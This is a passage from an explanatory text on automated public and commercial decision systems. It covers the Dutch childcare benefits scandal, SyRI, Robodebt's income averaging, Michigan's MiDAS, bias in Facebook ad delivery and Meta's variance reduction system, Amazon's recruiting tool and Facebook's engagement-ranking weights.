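The model was also less successful than its results suggest. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the claims it selected, but they counted unanswered letters against the claimant. In the agency's sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, claimants challenged 67 decisions and won 46 of those challenges.

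Officials also profiled people without using the model. When they suspected 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals of fraud, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants. They called one group of families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in these investigations was also discriminatory.

The department passed the scores to a team of fraud investigators that helped decide which groups to investigate. It also used the scores to choose addresses for inspection. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing scores with other agencies had not directly led to benefit cuts. But a parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that officials had treated a risk of error as a risk of fraud, although the model was meant to find errors. Officials had a financial reason to do so, because the tax office had to recover enough money to cover the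 cost of its fraud checks.

### Compensation in 2026

Nearly six years after the government fell, many victims are still waiting for full compensation. The government had completed nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases by early 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), a progress report to parliament. Many parents are also claiming for losses beyond the basic payment, and the government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. However, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675.

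The compensation scheme has also paid people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, these payments would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

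Children's cases remain especially contentious. In September 2026, EenVandaag (2026) reported in *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* that the government would not, for now, carry out a promised review of all cases in which children had gone into care. In November, the District Court of The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one victim. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. A bill to set clearer steps and deadlines for compensation has been before parliament since October (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

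### SyRI, student grants and Rotterdam

Another Dutch fraud system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), came under scrutiny in the same years. It combined records from several public bodies, including work, tax, benefit and debt records, and flagged people for fraud investigations, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court treated that secrecy as a reason to stop the system, whereas Wisconsin's Supreme Court had allowed judges to keep using COMPAS with warnings about its secret formula.

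The student finance agency, DUO, used a simpler method to check whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home had really moved out. Its fixed rules gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. The rules led inspectors to check students with a migration background much more often, although they did not use nationality or ethnicity. In March 2024 the education minister apologised after PwC found indirect discrimination, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

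From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. The city stopped using it after its audit office warned of possible bias. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests, and the city accidentally released the training data too, which allowed reporters to test the model. In 2023, Lighthouse and Wired reported that it used 315 inputs, including age, sex, Dutch-language skills and caseworkers' comments, and gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

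### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their findings in June 2025. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to identify new welfare applications that needed investigation before approval. It used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that showed how much each input contributed to a score, so caseworkers could see why the model had flagged someone.

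The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though nationality was not an input. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. This greatly reduced the difference in tests, and in 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on real applications.

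In the pilot, Smart Check was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. One likely reason is that the correction had been fitted to old investigations, and the real applicants differed from the people in them. The model also flagged more applicants than the existing process did, but was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones who needed investigation.

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam, had opposed the project because it treated people who needed help as suspects. The city's developers had hoped to answer such objections with a model that was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. The pilot showed neither advantage, and Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023.

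## Robodebt: automated debt notices in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, unlike the Dutch model, which used machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government applied this rule to old tax records and told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money for benefits they had received years earlier. The rule's central calculation was a single division, which was appropriate for very few of the people it affected.

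The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink program, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. For years, Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer read the file, contacted the person and could require the employer to supply exact pay records.

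In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and it later added more years. It expected this to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider welfare package was meant to save over five years. These figures come from Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reproduces the overview by Catherine Holmes, who led a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. The planners assumed that so many discrepancies meant a lot of unrecovered debt. But a discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the riskiest cases from those years, which probably accounted for most of the money.

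### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Employers gave the tax office only a total for the year or for a period of employment. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, or agreed that the total was right, the software used income averaging, which spread the total evenly over the employer's stated period, often all 26 fortnights of the year. When the average was higher than the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

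Suppose, under simplified rules, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. A person can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. She receives 13 payments of $600, or $7,800, and is entitled to all of it.

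Mia's employer reports $26,000 for the year, so averaging shows $1,000 in every fortnight. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200. The software therefore records an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights and creates a debt of $5,200, although Mia owes nothing. A 10% penalty, called a recovery fee, raises the debt to $5,720.

Averaging could also miss a real debt. Suppose Tom claims the benefit all year but conceals that he earned $400 a fortnight for half the year. He should have received $100 less in each of those 13 fortnights, so he owes $1,300. Averaged over the year, his earnings are $200 a fortnight, which he may earn without losing benefit, so the software finds no debt. Glenn confirmed that averaging favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others.

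The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the royal commission, wrote in The Conversation that few recipients fit that description. Among those with earnings, the share with a stable income over the year was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for the main unemployment and student benefits, and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, and more than 80% at times earned over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

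### The checks that disappeared

Before Robodebt, officials rarely used averaging, and often did so with the recipient's agreement that it gave a fair picture. Robodebt made averaging the default and reversed the burden of proof. Recipients now had to produce evidence to disprove a debt, whereas Human Services had previously gathered the evidence to establish it.

Many people could not provide evidence of their past income. The department asked about income from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department could still legally demand records from employers but stopped doing so, which left people to find the evidence themselves without that legal power.

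Glenn describes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010. Her employer's record covered the whole financial year, so the system averaged her pay across months when she no longer worked there. She did not respond to the first letter, and the system raised a debt of $5,874.53. She then sent bank statements and an employment contract, but could not get payslips because the business had changed owners several times. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. Her debt was eventually cut to zero.

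The letters made mistakes more likely. They asked people to confirm their income for the year without explaining what would happen next. Mr S, a security guard with irregular shifts, confirmed the correct total and received a debt of $3,777.43, which also fell to zero on review. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Letters also went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

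The department could have foreseen that it would probably rely on averaging in most cases, because only about 40% of people made contact during its 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The planned savings depended on cutting staff review. In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release of about 1,000 cases to 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as staff had investigated in a year. It had not properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens with users. The online system worked so badly that the department later had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

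Nobody knows what share of the debts were false. Critics cited an error rate of 20%. As Glenn pointed out, this was the share of people who explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt. He also noted that it had been about the same under the manual process. But the figure is little evidence that the other 80% had correct debts, because they included people who never saw a letter and people like Mr S who confirmed a total without knowing how the system would use it. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

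### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That November, a policy official there wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

In a February 2015 document, Human Services told ministers that Social Services believed the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, a draft for cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. A new law would have had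 to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits for years, and it would have faced opposition in parliament.

Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, sometimes won because an average could not prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight. One decision, on 8 March 2017, explicitly found averaging unlawful, according to the Law Society Journal (LSJ). Human Services corrected the debts in the cases it lost, but it did not seek an appeal and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

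The Ombudsman's inquiry did more to protect the scheme than to stop it. In April 2017 Glenn concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. This was weak reassurance, because the problem was the information the department didn't have. The same report lists five debts that staff reduced after looking at better evidence, including one that fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21. These cases came from complaints, not a random sample, but they show how wrong a debt could be and still meet Glenn's standard.

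Social Services misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. It provided new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, but withheld the advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but claimed that the process had since changed to let recipients correct the tax office's figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity. Human Services staff also contributed heavily to the Ombudsman's report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful.

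In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

### The Amato case

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method.

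Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the second case for Deanna Amato. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink claimed $2,754 from her and sent letters to her old address. She learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund, which Carney (2019) puts at $1,709.87. Her situation was much like Mia's. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second half.

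In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and it conceded Amato's case the same month. Shortly after the announcement, in orders agreed by both sides, the court called the conclusion that she owed money "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports.

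In 2020 the Australian government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. These amounts do not measure how much the government had falsely claimed, because some people had been overpaid. The royal commission could not determine how many, or whether their real debts were large enough to be worth collecting.

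### Mistake or deception?

Recipients had also started a class action, which the government settled in November 2020. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that a stuff-up should usually be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation (The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021)).

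The royal commission, which began in 2022, received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. In July 2023 Holmes concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of a legal basis. People had gone without necessities, and some had taken their own lives. Holmes found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, contrary to the impression ministers had given over the years. Her 57 recommendations included a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

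The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published on 11 March 2026, found that two of the six people referred to the commission in a sealed chapter had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had told Social Services officers in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. It also found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out the 2014 legal advice and then misrepresenting it.

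The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. Their most important admissions came in its hearings, and prosecutors cannot legally use that testimony against them in a criminal trial. The commission thought the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four: Morrison and the former officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. The royal commission had referred Morrison for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The anti-corruption commission decided he was entitled to rely on his department's advice, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison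 conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this decision as a rejection of the royal commission's findings against him.

The two inquiries disagreed about Withnell as well as Morrison. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal no longer needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought colleagues might have persuaded Withnell of this by late February 2015, so it did not find that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee. It still concluded that he had deliberately hidden the use of averaging from the department responsible for the law.

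### The second settlement

The royal commission's evidence allowed the class action's lawyers to reopen the 2021 settlement, under which recipients had shared about $112 million. The lawyers could now argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement. The headnote to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

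About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, above the $1.7 billion the whole 2015 package was meant to save.

In September 2026 parliament passed a law to protect the compensation payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government had said it would exempt them from tax and from the income tests for other benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that recipients should get their money before the end of the year. The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*,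 2026).

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had already tried something similar with unemployment benefits. It began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, when the state was short of money and its auditor had criticised the unemployment agency for missing overpayments. The software checked claims for signs of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that it then automatically issued fraud findings and large fines, and that the state later acknowledged no person had double-checked its conclusions.

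MiDAS issued accusations of fraud, which were more serious than the claims in most Robodebt notices. The Australian system told people they had been overpaid, although its 10% penalty implied that they were to blame. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that lawyers who challenged the fraud accusations found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. By then the state had seized some claimants' wages and tax refunds, and others had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

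The best-known statistic about MiDAS is its 93% error rate, which is the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) traces it to an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The rate probably does not hold for all the cases. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which would be at most 80% of the cases if each person had one. Either figure means that most of the accusations were false.

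Michigan changed the system in 2015 and began repaying people, but for years it fought a class action over the further harm. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek monetary compensation, and that October the state agreed to pay 20 million US dollars. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, partly because it excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date.

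## Job and housing adverts on Facebook

Someone who misses a job because an algorithm never showed them the advert usually doesn't find out, whereas the people Robodebt and MiDAS wrongly accused eventually did, in some cases only from a debt collector. Researchers therefore had to buy adverts themselves and check who saw them to learn whether Facebook showed job and housing adverts to different groups of people.

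Online advertising has two steps. The advertiser first writes the advert, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advert. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

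Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Facebook's news feed ranks posts by similar predictions.

Suppose a timber company bids $2 per click, and the software predicts that a typical man has a 1.2% chance of clicking and a typical woman 1.0%. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 2.4 cents in an auction for a man and 2.0 cents in one for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 2.2 cents, every man sees the advert and no woman does, although the company bid the same for both and women were almost as likely to click. Rival bids vary in practice, so real audiences are less lopsided, but an auction can still turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an advert.

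Public criticism at first focused on how advertisers chose their audiences. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing adverts that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later stopped advertisers from selecting by age, gender or postcode for housing, jobs and credit, but this did not change how its delivery system chose who in the audience saw an advert. When the US housing department sued in 2019, Facebook said the department had no evidence that the delivery system contributed to discrimination.

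### Identical audiences, different viewers

Ali, Korolova and colleagues provided such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. In each comparison, the adverts ran at the same time, targeted the same audience and had the same budget, so that competition from other advertisers affected them all equally. The budgets had to match because budget alone changes who sees an advert. The people who saw one advert were over 55% male when its budget was very low and under 45% male when it was high, probably because advertisers compete harder for women and low-budget campaigns lose the auctions to reach them.

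Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people who saw an advert, but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include it. They built an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and 890,000 Black voters from another. Facebook reported where viewers were, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. They excluded the viewers outside the chosen regions, about 10% of the total.

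The researchers then advertised 11 types of job, using five different pictures for each. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

The figures for gender are more reliable than those for race. In the job tests, the white and Black voters lived in different regions, so a regional difference in demand for taxi work would have looked like a racial one. The researchers avoided this problem with housing adverts by running each one twice, the second time with the races swapped between regions. The audiences still differed, at about 73% Black for luxury rentals and 51% Black for cheap houses for sale. The researchers tested only their own adverts, and other adverts for the same jobs or homes may reach different audiences.

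### Pictures that only the software could see

The uneven audiences could have arisen because Facebook's software reacted to whoever clicked first. To test this, Ali and colleagues chose five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women. They made a 98% transparent copy of each, which looked like a white square to people but still contained the picture. The headline, text and link were the same in every advert.

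When the researchers aimed these adverts at all US adults, the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, and the feminine ones reached an audience that was about 45% male. The invisible copies reached nearly the same audiences as the originals. Viewers could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images and predicted whom they would interest. The researchers had asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, not to find people likely to click, so Facebook itself chose to match the pictures to different audiences.

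The effect was smaller in a narrower audience, where the shares of men were 43% and 39%. The experiment also does not show whether the predictions were accurate. Men may in fact be more likely to click on a masculine picture and to have worked in a sawmill.

### Jobs with the same qualifications

US law lets advertisers favour people with the qualifications a job requires. A platform could therefore argue that its software sends adverts for lumber jobs to men because more men are qualified for the work. To address this argument, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but were at companies or in industries with different shares of women.

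| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries. If more men than women in the audience are qualified to drive, that affects both adverts equally, as does any difference in how many men and women are online. Neither difference can therefore explain why one advert reaches a larger share of women than the other. Because the test compares the two adverts with each other, it doesn't require an audience with equal numbers of qualified men and women.

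The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women in all nine trials. On LinkedIn, the difference was significant in only one of nine trials, and only barely, so it could easily be due to chance.

LinkedIn's result is less certain than Facebook's. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' counties, which LinkedIn withheld for roughly a third or more of the views. Some of the LinkedIn samples were also small. The researchers could have missed a modest skew, though probably not one as large as Facebook's.

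In these trials the researchers had asked for people likely to apply, as most employers would. When they repeated the Facebook trials and asked only for the widest reach, the gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of nine trials. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore seems to explain only part of the skew.

The study's design rules out differences in qualifications but not in preferences, so Facebook could still reply that women are more interested in Instacart than in Domino's. Outsiders cannot see how accurate its predictions were. Even a prediction that is accurate for women in general is a poor reason to hide a job from a woman who would have applied. If the software never shows her the advert, it also gets no data on whether she would have clicked.

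### The settlement and the variance reduction system

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed.

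Meta also agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts. Meta (2023) acknowledged that even without targeting by gender, age or postcode, people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an advert. Its remedy, the variance reduction system (VRS), works as follows:

1. Meta estimates each group's share of all the advert views that the chosen audience received on its platforms in the past 30 days. This is the target mix.
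2. Once the advert is running, Meta measures each group's share of its views. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.
3. If the two mixes differ, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring them closer.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the target mix and its share of an advert's views. Suppose women account for 55% of the target mix but only 40% of the views. The difference is 15 points for women and 15 for men, so the variance is 15%, the share of views that would have to move from men to women to match the target mix.

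The part of the system that adjusts bids uses the latest group totals and a numerical summary of the user, but doesn't receive anyone's race or gender. It has learned from past data which adjustments reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the effect is the same as using race and gender directly.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it. Guidehouse found in its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), that Meta exceeded every target for May to August 2024. The report's table covers housing adverts with more than 1,000 views.

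| Limit on variance | Adverts required to meet it | Adverts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse ran no adverts of its own.

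The targets also have gaps. They measure views, not people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give every advert the same weight, however many people see it. Using data on about 33,000 political adverts, Imana, Shen and colleagues calculated that a platform could meet the 81% target while exempting the largest adverts, which accounted for 79% of all views. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this.

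The same researchers carried out the first independent test of VRS. They ran each advert twice, labelling one copy as housing to switch VRS on. The adverts were for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the label. In all 18 comparisons, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

This result is partly circular. The researchers didn't know Meta's target mix, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts with VRS, which makes those adverts look closer to the target. Comparing audiences directly avoids this problem. A hair product advert that would stereotypically interest Black women reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with the housing label.

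With an employment or credit label, the same advert's audience was still 55–60% Black. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to these categories, but the settlement's targets do not cover them. The comparison, which used one advert and three runs per label, tentatively suggests that Meta corrected job adverts much less than housing adverts.

On average, VRS also reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advert, both groups saw it less with VRS. When the researchers instead split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than with VRS. An ordinary advertiser could not easily do this, but Meta could do it for them.

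VRS was still in use in June 2025, when *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described it as applying to housing, employment and credit adverts. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no compliance report after the fifth. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since. Meta still had special categories for housing, employment and financial adverts in September, according to changes recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), but it can impose such rules on advertisers without running VRS.

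### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon built software for a later stage of hiring, after people have applied. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, describes an experimental program that gave job candidates one to five stars. A team had been developing it since 2014. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the team trained it on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

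By 2015 Amazon had realised its recruiting program was not rating candidates for technical jobs fairly. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Super Punch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which quotes the Reuters report, adds that the program favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the program neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure the program would not discriminate in other ways. Removing citizenship from the Dutch benefits model had likewise changed little.

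Amazon may have abandoned its recruiting tool because it worked poorly, as well as because it was biased. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), another copy of the report, says the technology was returning results "almost at random". Such results would have been useless to recruiters even if the tool had treated men and women equally.

The public knows very little about whether Amazon's hiring tool affected real applicants. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says that Amazon abandoned its "use" by early 2017, while Reuters calls the tool experimental and Recruiter calls it a trial project. Amazon has not published the model, its error rates or the number of people it scored. Researchers could test how Facebook delivered adverts by buying some, but outsiders could not submit CVs to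 Amazon's tool and see their star ratings.

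## Engagement ranking on Facebook and X

Facebook ranks ordinary posts much as it ranks adverts, by predicting how each user will react to them. Nobody bids to place ordinary posts, so Facebook decides how much weight to give each kind of reaction. In 2018 it began to weight comments far more heavily than likes, and within a year its own researchers were warning that this rewarded anger. Researchers have since run experiments with thousands of users of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) to test whether ranked feeds also change people's political views.

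### How reactions become a ranking

For each post it could show a user, the software predicts the probability of several reactions, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (probability of a reaction × weight of that reaction)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

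Facebook's 2018 weights came from a measure it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* takes them from the documents that Frances Haugen leaked. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* gives the same weights except for event replies, which it puts at 5, or 30 for a significant one.

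Suppose the feed can show a user either one friend's holiday photo or another friend's post insulting supporters of a political party. The table uses invented probabilities and the 2018 weights.

| Reaction | Weight | Holiday photo | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% (0.20 points) | 4% (0.04 points) |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% (0.20 points) | 6% (0.30 points) |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% (0.01 points) | 2% (0.10 points) |
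| Significant comment | 30 | 1% (0.30 points) | 4% (1.20 points) |
| Score | | 0.71 | 1.64 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insulting post scores more than twice as high because it is more likely to start an argument, and angry comments earn as many points as kind ones.

Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If the insulting post came from a stranger, its score would fall to 0.49 and the photo would rank higher. The multipliers did not similarly demote arguments between friends. Facebook's full system had many more parts, but the points and multipliers created the basic incentive.

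### Why Facebook changed the weights

When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018, he said it was for users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

Staff gave a second reason in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in a training video, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

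Facebook set the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much the extra feedback would increase posting. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. The surveys found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, yet Facebook gave even a reshare without text five times the weight of a like.

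The change helped the business by slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close friends more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### Publishers and parties turn to anger

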